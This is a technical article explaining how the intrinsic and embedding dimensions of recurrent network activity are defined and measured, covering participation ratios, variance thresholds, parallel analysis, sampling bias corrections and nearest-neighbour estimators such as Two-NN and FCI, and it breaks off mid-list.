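# Intrinsic and embedding dimension of recurrent network activity, and what a low value shows about learned structure

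## Two ways to count the dimensions of a recurrent network's activity

A recurrent neural network is a network of simple computing units that feed back on one another, so its activity at each step depends on the current input and its activity at the previous step. Engineers have used such networks for speech, text and other sequences, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks as models of brain circuits. A typical network has a few hundred units, so its state at any moment is a list of a few hundred numbers. But the states a trained network passes through often stay close to a curve or surface, so far fewer numbers can approximately describe each state.

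The dimension of a recurrent network's activity is the number of ways the activity varies, which can be smaller than the number of units. People care about it because a low value looks like a sign that the network has learned the structure of its task. For example, if a network has to remember one direction and the activity of its 256 units varies along a single angle, the network seems to have learned what the task is about. But "dimension" can mean either intrinsic or embedding dimension, and the same activity can have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an embedding dimension of 50.

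### From an equation to a cloud of points

Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, trained networks of a standard kind. Without its small noise term, the update equation is

$$\mathbf{r}_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \alpha\, f\!\left(W\mathbf{r}_{t-1} + U\mathbf{u}_t + \mathbf{b}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the hidden state, the list of all the recurrent units' activities at step $t$, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the input at that step. Each unit sums the recurrent units' activities, weighted by the recurrent weights $W$, the inputs, weighted by $U$, and a constant from $\mathbf{b}$. It passes the sum through a nonlinear function $f$, which in these networks stays near zero for very negative sums and rises almost linearly for large positive ones. Then it moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from its old activity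 to the new value. With 20-millisecond steps and a 100-millisecond time constant, $\alpha$ is 0.2. Separate output weights turn the hidden state into the network's answer. Training, almost always by gradient descent, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error.

In one of the tasks, a direction appears and the network must immediately respond in that direction. A trial lasts about 150 steps and produces one hidden state per step. Each state is a list of 256 numbers, one per unit, and so is a point in a space with 256 axes. Successive states trace a path through this space, and trials with different directions trace different paths. Fadanni and colleagues ran 200 trials per network and pooled the states, which gave about 30,000 points per network.

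Neuroscientists do the same with recordings from brains. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, describe a table with one row per neuron and one column per moment, where each column is a point. Pooling the points discards their order in time and leaves the shape they form. This shape depends on the trials as well as on the network. If all 200 trials had shown the same direction, the points would have formed little more than one path.

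### One ring, two counts

The working assumption in this field is that the cloud lies on or near a manifold, which is a smooth curve, a smooth surface or a higher-dimensional version of these. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) uses a ring to distinguish intrinsic dimension from embedding dimension.

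Suppose a network stores an angle $\theta$, and its hidden states for all possible angles form a ring. The single number $\theta$ then determines where on the ring a state lies. A variable used this way is called a latent variable. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous latent variables that can label every point, which is 1 for the ring.

The embedding dimension counts something else: the straight, mutually perpendicular directions over which the points spread. Compare two rings.

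$$\text{flat: } (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ 0,\ 0,\ \dots) \qquad \text{warped: } \left(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2\theta,\ 0,\ \dots\right)$$

The flat ring fits in a plane, so its embedding dimension is 2. The warped ring rises and dips twice on the way round, like the rim of a potato crisp, and no plane holds it. It needs three directions. A further term in $\sin 2\theta$ would take it into a fourth, and one can carry on like this until the directions run out at $N$, the number of units, which Jazayeri and Ostojic call the ambient dimension. Through all of this the single angle goes on labelling every point. (In a real network the ring would sit at a slant to the axes, with every unit taking part. Tilting it changes neither count.)

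Jazayeri and Ostojic cite recordings from head-direction cells in mice, neurons that track which way the animal faces. The cells' joint activity formed a twisted ring, with an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an embedding dimension well above that. In *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, the neuroscientist Matthew Perich (2026) describes grid cells, which help rats navigate. Their activity lies on a doughnut-shaped surface. Two variables specify a position on that surface, which spreads over about six straight directions in a space with one axis for each of more than a hundred recorded neurons. All three numbers are legitimate counts of the activity's dimensions.

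The usual tool for counting straight directions is the covariance matrix. The covariance of two units is the product of their deviations from their own averages, averaged over all the points. It is large and positive when the units rise and fall together. The covariances of all pairs form an $N \times N$ matrix, whose eigenvectors are the principal components. These are perpendicular directions through the cloud of points. The first runs along the cloud's longest axis, and each later one runs along the longest axis perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Each component's eigenvalue is the variance of the points along it.

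For the warped ring, with all angles equally common, the three eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/8, or about 44, 44 and 11 percent of the total variance. The ring spans three directions, but a common rule, counting the components needed to hold 80 percent of the variance, gives two. Raising the threshold to 90 percent gives three. The participation ratio, a soft count in which weak directions add only a little, gives about 2.5. So even for a noiseless ring with a known formula, the reported embedding dimension depends partly on a convention. None of these rules gives 1, the ring's intrinsic dimension. Finding that requires methods that use small neighbourhoods, where a short piece of any smooth ring is nearly straight.

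### Pre-activations, gain and chaos

In the update equation, the summed input inside the brackets is the pre-activation, and the output of $f$ is the post-activation. Many theoretical papers take the pre-activation as the state variable and compute the post-activation from it, so a reader has to check which one an author measured. Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025) point out in *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics* that the choice doesn't affect the intrinsic dimension if $f$ is continuous and never sends two different inputs to the same output. The number of straight directions can still change, because $f$ bends the space. In their example, a ring network's pre-activations settle into a plane, but in the limit of many neurons its post-activations don't fit into any finite number of straight directions.

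Before training, each recurrent weight is usually drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $g^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of units. Dividing by $N$ keeps a unit's summed input about the same size in networks of different sizes, and the gain $g$ sets how strongly the units drive one another. In a large network without input, activity dies away when $g$ is below 1. When $g$ is above 1, the network is chaotic, and two nearly identical states move apart exponentially fast until they are unrelated. The starting weights can matter long after training begins. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (2020), gradient descent solved several tasks with changes that were small compared with the initial random weights.

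The two kinds of dimension also differ in chaotic networks. Clark (2026) calculated the full set of rates at which nearby states separate or converge in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*. Those rates give an estimate of the dimension of the attractor, the set of states the network ends up visiting. This estimate stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables, but the participation ratio describes a flat subspace, so it changes when one swaps pre-activations for post-activations.

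### What the two counts might mean

Jazayeri and Ostojic proposed that the intrinsic dimension reflects which variables the activity encodes, and that the embedding dimension reflects how the circuit processes them.

The first half of the proposal depends on what different brain areas have to represent. In the primary visual cortex, responses to striped patterns lie along a circle that corresponds to the orientation of the stripes. Motor cortex seems to carry information about the current movement and little about the context or the movement after next. The idea is harder to check in the areas between these two, because nobody knows which latent variables the brain uses for complex tasks or, therefore, how many dimensions to expect.

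The second half rests on the hypothesis that whatever receives the activity, whether another brain area or a network's output layer, takes a weighted sum of it, which projects the activity onto one direction. What such a linear readout can extract depends on how the manifold sits in the space, and extra directions help. Suppose $\theta$ is a compass heading, and a readout with a threshold must respond to north and south but not to east and west. This is impossible on the flat ring, because a straight cut divides a circle into two arcs, and any arc that contains both north and south also contains east or west. It is easy on the warped ring, because the third coordinate, $\tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2\theta$, is positive around north and south and negative around east and west.

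More dimensions also let several readouts work without interfering with one another. In the motor cortex of monkeys, activity before a movement and activity during it occupy orthogonal subspaces, which may be why preparing to reach does not trigger the reach.

Extra embedding dimensions can worsen generalisation, meaning correct answers for cases outside the training examples. A large term in $\cos 20\theta$, for example, warps the ring so strongly that neighbouring angles end up far apart. A readout fitted at a dozen angles may be badly wrong at the angles in between. On this view, a good embedding has enough directions for the distinctions that matter and still keeps similar situations close together. Fadanni and colleagues describe a related tension between robustness, which favours low-dimensional codes, and ease of readout, which favours high-dimensional ones.

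The proposal is attractive, but much of it was conjecture when it appeared. Jazayeri and Ostojic acknowledge that direct evidence for perpendicular linear readouts in the brain is lacking. They see no prior reason to assume linear readouts in areas that represent abstract variables, and suggest that the embedding there may have more to do with controllability, the ability to use one representation under different plans. Artificial networks are well suited to testing these ideas because the experimenter sets the task and can inspect every weight. In 2021, however, Jazayeri and Ostojic still described the systematic measurement of both dimensions in network models as "an open issue". Fadanni and colleagues have since applied linear and nonlinear estimators to networks trained on twenty tasks, with ten networks per task.

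### The inference and its rivals

A recurrent network can encode a variable without having learned it. For example, if an untrained network receives an input that moves around a circle, and its gain is low enough to prevent chaos, its hidden states will follow a closed loop that encodes the input's angle.

The inference from low-dimensional activity to learned task structure needs testing. Fadanni and colleagues come close to making it when they describe the low intrinsic dimension of their trained networks as fundamentally related to the task structure. Plots of activity can invite the same inference. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026), a network learned to remember locations on a track, and its activity in the first two principal components formed a loop that mapped onto the track. The paper acknowledges that this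 evidence is correlative, and it remains unclear whether the low-dimensional picture is enough to explain the computation. The same task can also produce different pictures. For a memory task with three on-off inputs, standard training gives activity that mirrors the cube formed by the eight possible outputs, but *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports networks that solve the task with different dynamics after training that penalised similarity to the standard solution.

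A low value is evidence of learned task structure only to the extent that it would be unlikely without that structure. At least four other things can produce a low value.

1. The initial weights may be enough, since Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar (2022), in *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks*, showed that untrained chaotic networks already concentrate their activity in a small fraction of the available directions.
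2. The training method may favour low-dimensional solutions among the many that work: Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, could move networks from high-dimensional chaos to orderly low-dimensional activity by turning up one training parameter.
3. The inputs and the length of the recording may leave the activity little chance to spread, and once Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, allowed for realistic recording times, random networks matched the dimension of activity in primate motor cortex.
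4. The choice of measure may decide the verdict, because for common neural codes, as De and Chaudhuri proved, the number of straight directions needed to hold a fixed share of the variance grows at least exponentially with the number of latent variables.

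## The participation ratio and other linear counts

Every linear count of dimension starts from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the hidden states along the principal components. The rank, which is the number of eigenvalues above zero, is rarely informative. As *The spectrum of covariance matrices of randomly connected recurrent neuronal networks* notes, the fluctuations of $N$ units often span all $N$ directions, and even a little independent noise in every unit is enough to make them do so. The counts that people use instead give weak directions little or no weight, but differ greatly in how they do so.

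### The participation ratio

Write $\lambda_i$ for the eigenvalues and $p_i$ for each one's share of the total variance. The participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, each of the $D$ has a $1/D$ share of the variance, the squared shares sum to $1/D$, and the ratio is $D$. If the $D$ nonzero eigenvalues are unequal, the ratio is between 1 and $D$. For example, if three components have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the variance, the squared shares sum to 0.38 and the ratio is about 2.6.

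Squaring gives the largest shares most of the weight. If one component holds a share $s$ of the variance, the sum of squares is at least $s^2$, so the participation ratio is at most $1/s^2$. For $s$ = 80 percent, the maximum is 1.56, no matter how many directions split the other 20 percent.

The ratio can therefore fall below the intrinsic dimension. Suppose a network stores five independent quantities, each along its own straight direction, and the first accounts for 80 percent of the variance and the others for 5 percent each. Labelling a state takes five numbers, but the ratio is 1/(0.64 + 0.01), or about 1.5. Recanatesi, Bradde and colleagues (2022), in *A scale-dependent measure of system dimensionality*, analyse a more extreme case, a Gaussian cloud of points whose $k$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $k^{-4}$. Such a cloud can fill 19 dimensions and still have a participation ratio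 of only about 1.17.

The participation ratio can be smaller than the intrinsic dimension, although the rank cannot. Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, conclude roughly that every linear count is an upper bound on the intrinsic dimension when the true dimension is below 20, based on tests on synthetic data. But they drew all their latent signals from a single distribution, so the signals had about equal variance, and the conclusion doesn't carry over to a network that stores one variable on a much larger scale than the others. A participation ratio of 1.5 may mean that a network tracks one thing, or that the trials varied one thing far more than the rest.

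One can also compute the ratio without any eigenvalues. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* gives a form equivalent to

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{N\,\mathrm{E}(\sigma^2)^2}{\mathrm{E}(\sigma^4) + (N-1)\,\mathrm{E}(C_{ij}^2)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a unit, $C_{ij}$ is the covariance of two different units, and E is an average over units or pairs. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, work out the case where all units have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. The ratio is then $N/(1+(N-1)\rho^2)$. For 256 units and a correlation of 0.2, that gives about 23, and adding more units can never raise it above $1/\rho^2$, which is 25. A correlation of 0.2 is barely visible in a scatter plot of two units, but each unit has 255 partners. (Large random networks show the same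 sensitivity to weak correlations, as Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2025), in *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, point out.)

### Variance thresholds

A variance threshold is a simpler measure that counts how many of the largest components are needed to hold a chosen percentage of the variance, as the 80 and 90 percent rules did for the warped ring. Depending on the spectrum, the choice of percentage can change the count greatly or hardly at all.

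| Shares of the variance | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten components with 10% each | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, halving each time | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 3.0 |
| 80%, then four with 5% each | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 80%, then a hundred with 0.2% each | 1 | 51 | 76 | 96 | 1.6 |

The last row resembles a network with one strong signal and a little noise in every unit. Raising the threshold from 80 to 90 percent increases the count from 1 to 51, and nearly all the added directions are noise. The hundred weak directions barely affect the participation ratio, which is useful if they are noise but misleading if the network uses them.

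There is no agreed percentage. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* counts components up to 80 percent and computes the participation ratio as a check. Altan and colleagues chose 90 percent because it gave the correct dimension on their noise-free linear data, but that test can't be repeated on data whose dimension is unknown. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) uses 95 percent for recurrent networks that classify users' requests. *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses 75 percent and reports qualitatively similar results for thresholds from 20 to 90 percent.

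Those last two papers call their count the "intrinsic dimensionality", but it is an embedding dimension. For a flat ring, both thresholds would give 2. The label matters when a paper compares the count with a theoretical value. For the request classifiers, earlier work suggested one dimension fewer than the number of classes. The measured count was often lower, and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* takes this as a sign that the networks encode the task more compactly than expected. But a 95 percent threshold can lower the count by itself. With 26 classes and activity spread evenly over the expected 25 directions, the count is 24. It drops further if some classes are closer together than others.

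Studies also differ in which data they pool. *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* runs a separate analysis at each time step, so its count describes how trials differ at a given moment. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* pools the last 200 milliseconds of the stimulus period over all trials before computing the participation ratio of a 256-unit network. Pooling also includes how activity changes within each trial. If every trial followed the same curved path, the pooled count would be 2 or more, and the count at any single step would be zero.

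### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis replaces the fixed percentage with a comparison against chance. The version that Altan and colleagues used goes as follows.

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real data.
2. Shuffle each unit's values across the samples, independently of the other units. Every unit keeps its own distribution of activity, and any correlation that remains between units is accidental.
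3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffle 200 times.
4. Keep each real component whose eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues of the same rank. The number kept is the dimension.

This method counts the directions with more shared variance than chance would produce, and chance produces less as the number of samples grows. For 256 units with equal variances, random-matrix theory puts the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled data at about 2.9 times the average for 500 samples and 1.2 times the average for 30,000. The first component therefore needs over 1.1 percent of the variance to be counted in the smaller data set and just under 0.5 percent in the larger one. More data can raise the count even if the network is the same.

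The shuffle also destroys the order of the samples in time. Two units that drift slowly and independently will often look correlated over a short recording, but their shuffled versions won't, so parallel analysis can accept a component that is only slow drift.

Altan and colleagues tested all three linear counts on data with a known answer. They drew six latent signals from the firing rates of a monkey's motor cortex and mixed them with random weights into 96 artificial channels. Without noise, the 90 percent threshold, the participation ratio and parallel analysis all recovered the six dimensions. Then they passed each channel through a steep exponential function, which bends the six-dimensional sheet without adding any latent variables. All three counts were now far too high as estimates of the intrinsic dimension, with errors of up to more than 400 percent, which means over 30 dimensions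 in place of six. (*An intrinsic dimension estimator for neural manifolds* (2025) also reports that linear methods overestimate the intrinsic dimension of curved manifolds.)

Parallel analysis was the most robust of the three. It stayed accurate for milder exponentials and, on the unbent data, for true dimensions below 20 with at least 20 channels. It still overestimated the dimension at every noise level Altan and colleagues tested, down to noise with 1 percent of the signal's power. They rate the variance threshold as the least accurate method in their comparison.

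### Centring and rescaling

Covariances use deviations from the mean, and failing to subtract the mean changes the participation ratio. In many recurrent networks the activities can't go below zero, so the whole cloud of activity lies far from the origin. For example, a flat ring of radius 1, with its centre displaced from the origin by 2 perpendicular to the ring's plane, has a participation ratio of 2 when the mean is subtracted. Without centring, the offset acts as a third component with 80 percent of the total, and the ratio drops to about 1.5.

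The participation ratio of a dataset generally depends on which mean is subtracted. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, recommend subtracting each unit's average over the inputs to study how the activity encodes those inputs. Subtracting the average over the units for each input suits questions about how the units vary together.

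Rescaling the units also changes the participation ratio. Two uncorrelated units with variances of 1 and 9 have a ratio of 1.2, but dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation raises the ratio to 2. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* isolates this effect in a formula. When the standard deviation of the units' variances equals their mean, $N$ uncorrelated units have a ratio of only about $N/2$. Similarly, when Altan and colleagues multiplied each of their 96 channels by a random number between 1 and 10, most of the estimates fell, although the latent signals were unchanged.

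In an artificial network, dividing each unit's activity by its standard deviation gives a nearly silent unit the same weight as one that drives the output. Leaving the activities alone makes the participation ratio depend on scales that may be arbitrary. For example, if $f$ is zero for negative sums and proportional to the sum for positive ones, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activity without changing the network's output. The participation ratio still changes. A conclusion that holds for only one of the two versions probably reflects the scales.

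### Too few samples

All of this assumes the covariances are known exactly. In practice they are estimated from $P$ sampled states, and sometimes from only $Q$ of the units, which makes the participation ratio systematically too low.

The reason is easiest to see when the centred states all lie at the same distance $R$ from the origin. The true ratio $D$ then equals $R^4$ divided by the average of $(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y})^2$, where $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ are two independently drawn states. The more directions the states spread over, the closer to perpendicular two of them typically are, and the smaller this average. But the usual calculation averages over all $P^2$ pairs of samples, and $P$ of those pairs match a state with itself. For these the squared product is $R^4$, the largest value it can take. Working it through,

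$$\frac{1}{D_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \left(1-\frac{1}{P}\right)\frac{1}{D}$$

Sampling the units has the same effect, with units in the place of states. Chun and colleagues derive the combined rule for large $P$, $Q$ and $D$:

$$\frac{1}{D_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{D}$$

The reciprocal of the estimated participation ratio is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the number of samples, the number of units and the true value. As with electrical resistances in parallel, the smallest of the three has the most influence. If the true value is 50 and an experimenter has 100 samples of 64 units, the sum is 0.01 + 0.0156 + 0.02, and the estimate is about 22. If the experimenter observes all the units and samples only the inputs, the term for units drops out and the estimate is about 33. With 100 samples and 64 units, even a true value of a million would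 give an estimate of only about 39.

The rule holds only if the samples and the units are independent random draws, the states have roughly equal lengths, and the units' response patterns do too. Trained networks can easily violate the condition on lengths, for example when the activity stays near a resting point for most of a trial and then moves far from it during the response. Chun and colleagues' more general formula multiplies $P$ by the effective fraction of samples with large responses. If that fraction is a quarter, 100 samples bias the estimate as much as 25 would.

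This bias does little to weaken the claim that trained networks are low-dimensional when the measured value is very low. A true value of 3 measured with 100 independent samples comes out at about 2.9, while a true value of 50 would look like 3 only if the sample contained about three states. The bias matters more for mid-range values and for comparisons between networks or tasks with different numbers of samples, where the better-sampled one will look higher-dimensional even if their true values are equal.

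### The corrected estimator

Chun and colleagues leave out the pairs that cause the problem. The participation ratio is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both averages of products of activities. In each average, they keep only the terms in which all the samples are different and the two units are different. Centring complicates the formula because the mean is estimated from the same samples. Some terms then involve four different samples, so the method needs at least four. The computing time grows with the size of the data in the same way as for the ordinary estimate.

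With this change, the numerator and denominator are each correct on average. Their ratio is still biased, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages, but the bias is usually small. It vanishes to first order in some symmetric cases, such as a ring of states where the similarity of two states depends only on the difference between their angles and the trials cover all angles evenly.

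To correct for noise, the experimenter presents the same inputs twice and computes each product from activities in the first run and activities in the second. Noise that averages to zero and is independent between the runs then cancels out on average, but slow drift that affects both runs does not. Repeating the inputs is easy in a simulated network, because one can run every trial again with a new random seed. The correction may not be appropriate, however, because noise injected into a recurrent network circulates through the weights and becomes part of the activity, and the two-run estimate describes only the part that the inputs determine.

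In their main synthetic test, Chun and colleagues generated data with a true participation ratio of 50 and added noise with a variance of 0.2. They varied the number of inputs while keeping 100 units, then varied the number of units while keeping 200 inputs. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50, apart from a slight error when either number was very small. The rule above predicts about 29 for the ordinary estimate with 200 inputs and 100 units.

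They also used four sets of brain recordings made while the subjects viewed natural images, one from mice, two from macaques and one from humans. Nobody knows the true value for these, so they tested how much each estimate changed when they discarded part of the data. The corrected estimate changed least in all four. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic test, because a stable estimate can still be wrong.

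The test most relevant to artificial networks used the language model Llama 3, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages as inputs. All 4,096 units in each layer can be observed, so correcting for the sampling of units made almost no difference, and correcting only for the sampling of sentences worked as well as correcting for both. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was much too low in every layer, but it preserved the overall profile, a rise towards the middle layers followed by a fall. A biased estimate can therefore still rank conditions correctly if they all have the same number of samples.

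If every unit of a recurrent network is recorded and the question is about that particular network, correcting for inputs alone is right. If someone records only 64 of its 256 units, Chun and colleagues supply a version for finite populations that accounts for the full size. Comparing networks of different sizes is harder. If the units of a 64-unit network and a 256-unit network are random draws from the same infinite population with a ratio of 50, the rule above gives ratios of about 28 and 42, even with unlimited inputs and every unit recorded. Correcting for units as well would bring both back to 50. But training adjusts a network's units together, so they are not random draws, and the correction is less well justified for trained networks.

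### Time steps are not independent samples

Suppose an experimenter pools 200 trials of 150 steps each, which makes 30,000 points. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 in the update equation, each state keeps 80 percent of the previous one's activity, so consecutive points are nearly identical. Putting $P$ = 30,000 into the rule therefore wrongly suggests that there is no bias.

In the limiting case where activity stays constant during each trial, the 30,000 points contain only 200 different states, and the bias is that of $P$ = 200. The corrected estimator hardly helps, because it leaves out only the pairs that match a point with itself, which make up 150 of the 150² = 22,500 pairs of identical points in each trial. A natural adaptation is to leave out every pair from the same trial. Taking one state per trial, at a fixed moment, also avoids the problem, but the estimate then describes only the activity at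 that moment.

In real networks the effective number of samples lies somewhere between the number of trials and the number of points, depending on how fast the activity changes. In Mazzucato and colleagues' work on the taste cortex of rats, the estimated ceiling on the ratio depended on both the number and the duration of the trials. With about 5,000 trials per task, as in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, even one effective sample per trial leaves little bias, if the trials are different enough. Identical repeats don't add effective samples. A noiseless network that is repeatedly given the same eight directions has at most eight different states at any given step, so their participation ratio can't exceed 7. Smoothness in time can also lower the ratio in a way that extra trials don't correct, since even a long random walk in many dimensions has a small participation ratio.

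### The same ratio at different scales

A single participation ratio for the whole cloud of points doesn't show its structure at smaller scales. Recanatesi and colleagues draw a ball of radius $r$ around one point, compute the participation ratio of the points inside it, and average the result over many centres. They find that about a hundred centres are enough. Repeating this for a range of radii gives a curve of average participation ratio against radius.

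For 100,000 points along a noisy spiral drawn in a plane, the curve starts at 2 because the smallest balls contain only noise, which spreads in both directions. It dips to about 1 when the balls are large enough to contain a stretch of the line but too small to reach the next turn, then returns to 2 as they take in the whole spiral. The curve is similar for simulated activity that rotates in a plane, with noise added in many dimensions. It starts high at small radii, falls to 1 for the path of a single trajectory, and rises to 2 for the circle that the trajectory traces. For a Gaussian cloud stretched along one axis, the curve starts at 2, which is the cloud's intrinsic dimension, and falls towards 1 as the balls grow, so the overall ratio understates the intrinsic dimension.

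For a network that stores an angle on a warped ring, the useful part of the curve would be the dip at intermediate radii, where a piece of the ring is almost straight and longer than the noise is wide. There may be no such range if the noise is too strong or the ring too crumpled. Small balls also contain few points, and five points can't have a participation ratio above 4, so the small-sample bias returns where the measure is supposed to be most informative. Chun and colleagues therefore apply their correction inside each ball, but the correction still requires at least four points per ball.

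## Nonlinear estimators of intrinsic dimension and how they fail

A small patch of any smooth manifold is nearly flat, so estimators of intrinsic dimension use the distances between nearby points. If the hidden states cover a $D$-dimensional manifold evenly, the number of states within a small distance $r$ of any one of them grows as $r^D$. Doubling $r$ doubles the count on a ring, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by 64 on a six-dimensional manifold. The number of linear dimensions the manifold spans doesn't affect this growth, as long as $r$ is small compared with the scale on which the manifold bends.

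The usual test object is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. The distance along the spiral and the height locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2, but it spans three linear dimensions.

### Counting pairs

The physicists Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia introduced the correlation dimension in 1983 to measure the attractors of chaotic systems. It applies the growth law to all pairs of points at once. For $P$ points, the correlation integral is the share of pairs closer together than $r$:

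$$C(r) = \frac{2}{P(P-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Theta\!\left(r - \lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert\right)$$

Here $\Theta$ is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones, so the sum counts the pairs of points less than $r$ apart. For small $r$ the integral grows as $r^D$, so a plot of $\log C(r)$ against $\log r$ has a straight section with slope $D$.

The dimension is defined in the limit as $r$ shrinks to zero, where a finite data set has no pairs left. The reference article *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm* describes the estimation problem as "inherently ill-posed" for this reason. In practice the analyst picks a range of distances to fit, and this choice can determine the estimate. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, tried the method on 481 video frames of a rotating hand and found two straight sections. The section at short distances, which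 they would normally have used, gave a dimension of 19.7, while the section at longer distances gave 3.9.

### Distances to the nearest neighbours

Levina and Bickel's own estimator starts from a single point. They treat its surroundings as a random scatter of constant density and ask which $D$ makes the observed distances most probable. If $T_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, the answer is

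$$\hat{D}_K = \left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{T_K}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

In a high-dimensional ball most of the volume lies close to the surface, so most of the $K$ neighbours are nearly as far away as the farthest one. The logarithms are then small and the estimate is large. Dividing by $K-2$ instead of $K-1$ removes an upward bias of one eighth of the true value when $K = 10$.

The estimate from a single point is noisy, with a variance of about $D^2/(K-3)$. For a surface ($D = 2$) and ten neighbours ($K = 10$), the standard deviation is about 0.76. Levina and Bickel therefore average over all points and over values of $K$ from 10 to 20. Across a thousand random samples of the Swiss roll, with 1,000 points each, their estimates had a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The correlation dimension had a mean of 2.0 on the same samples, but its standard deviation was 0.24.

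Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, cut the neighbourhood down to two points. Their estimator, Two-NN, uses only the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ of the distance to the second neighbour to the distance to the first. Suppose the second neighbour is at distance $r_2$. If the density is constant, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$, so the chance that it lies within $r_2/x$ of the centre is the ratio of the two volumes, $(1/x)^D$. This gives

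$$\Pr(\mu > x) = x^{-D}, \qquad x \ge 1$$

which is a Pareto law with exponent $D$. The density has dropped out, because both distances shrink by the same factor where the points are more crowded. To apply the law, one computes $\mu$ for every point, sorts the values, and gives the $i$-th smallest the empirical probability $F = i/P$. The points $(\log\mu,\ -\log(1-F))$ should then lie on a straight line through the origin with slope $D$.

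A few isolated points with very large ratios can ruin the fit. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with heavy tails, Facco and colleagues got a slope of 6.05. After discarding the largest tenth of the ratios they got 22.16, and they made this step part of the method. Discarding those ratios left the slope for their Swiss roll unchanged at 2.01.

The Pareto law also explains why high dimensions are hard to estimate. Half of all points have a ratio above $2^{1/D}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.035 in twenty. Telling twenty dimensions from twenty-five means distinguishing ratios that differ in the third decimal place, and a small departure from constant density can hide that difference.

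### Using every distance

The full correlation integral, or FCI, uses large distances as well as small ones, at the price of a stronger assumption about the data. Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, assume that the points lie on a flat $D$-dimensional subspace and spread equally in all its directions. They subtract the mean and divide each point by its length, which puts every point on a sphere of radius 1. The expected share of pairs closer than $r$ is then known exactly for every $r$, and in terms of $D$ it can be written as

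$$\rho(r) = \frac{\int_0^{\varphi(r)} \sin^{D-2}\!\beta\; d\beta}{\int_0^{\pi} \sin^{D-2}\!\beta\; d\beta}, \qquad \varphi(r) = \arccos\!\left(1-\frac{r^2}{2}\right)$$

Here $\varphi(r)$ is the angle at the centre between two points a distance $r$ apart. For $D = 2$ the points lie on a circle and the formula reduces to $\varphi/\pi$. For larger $D$ the formula gives an S-shaped curve that rises around $r = \sqrt{2}$, the distance between two points in perpendicular directions. The rise gets steeper as $D$ grows, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Fitting the curve to the measured shares gives $D$.

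Because the method uses every pair of points, it needs few points. In Erba and colleagues' tests on flat hypercubes, 100 points gave errors of about 1 percent, almost regardless of dimension, up to 1,000 dimensions. The method also worked on data that violated the assumption of equal spread, such as points drawn only from the corners of a cube.

For points spread equally over $D$ flat directions, the average squared cosine of the angle between two of them is $1/D$. This average also determines the participation ratio when all states have equal length. FCI applied to a whole cloud is therefore closely related to the participation ratio, and it too overestimates the dimension of curved manifolds. On the Swiss roll, which is two-dimensional, Fadanni and colleagues got 2.73.

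Their remedy, local FCI or lFCI, is to fit the curve within neighbourhoods and throw out those where the assumptions fail.

1. Choose about 100 points at random as centres. Around each, take the $K$ nearest neighbours for a range of values of $K$, and estimate the dimension of each neighbourhood with FCI.
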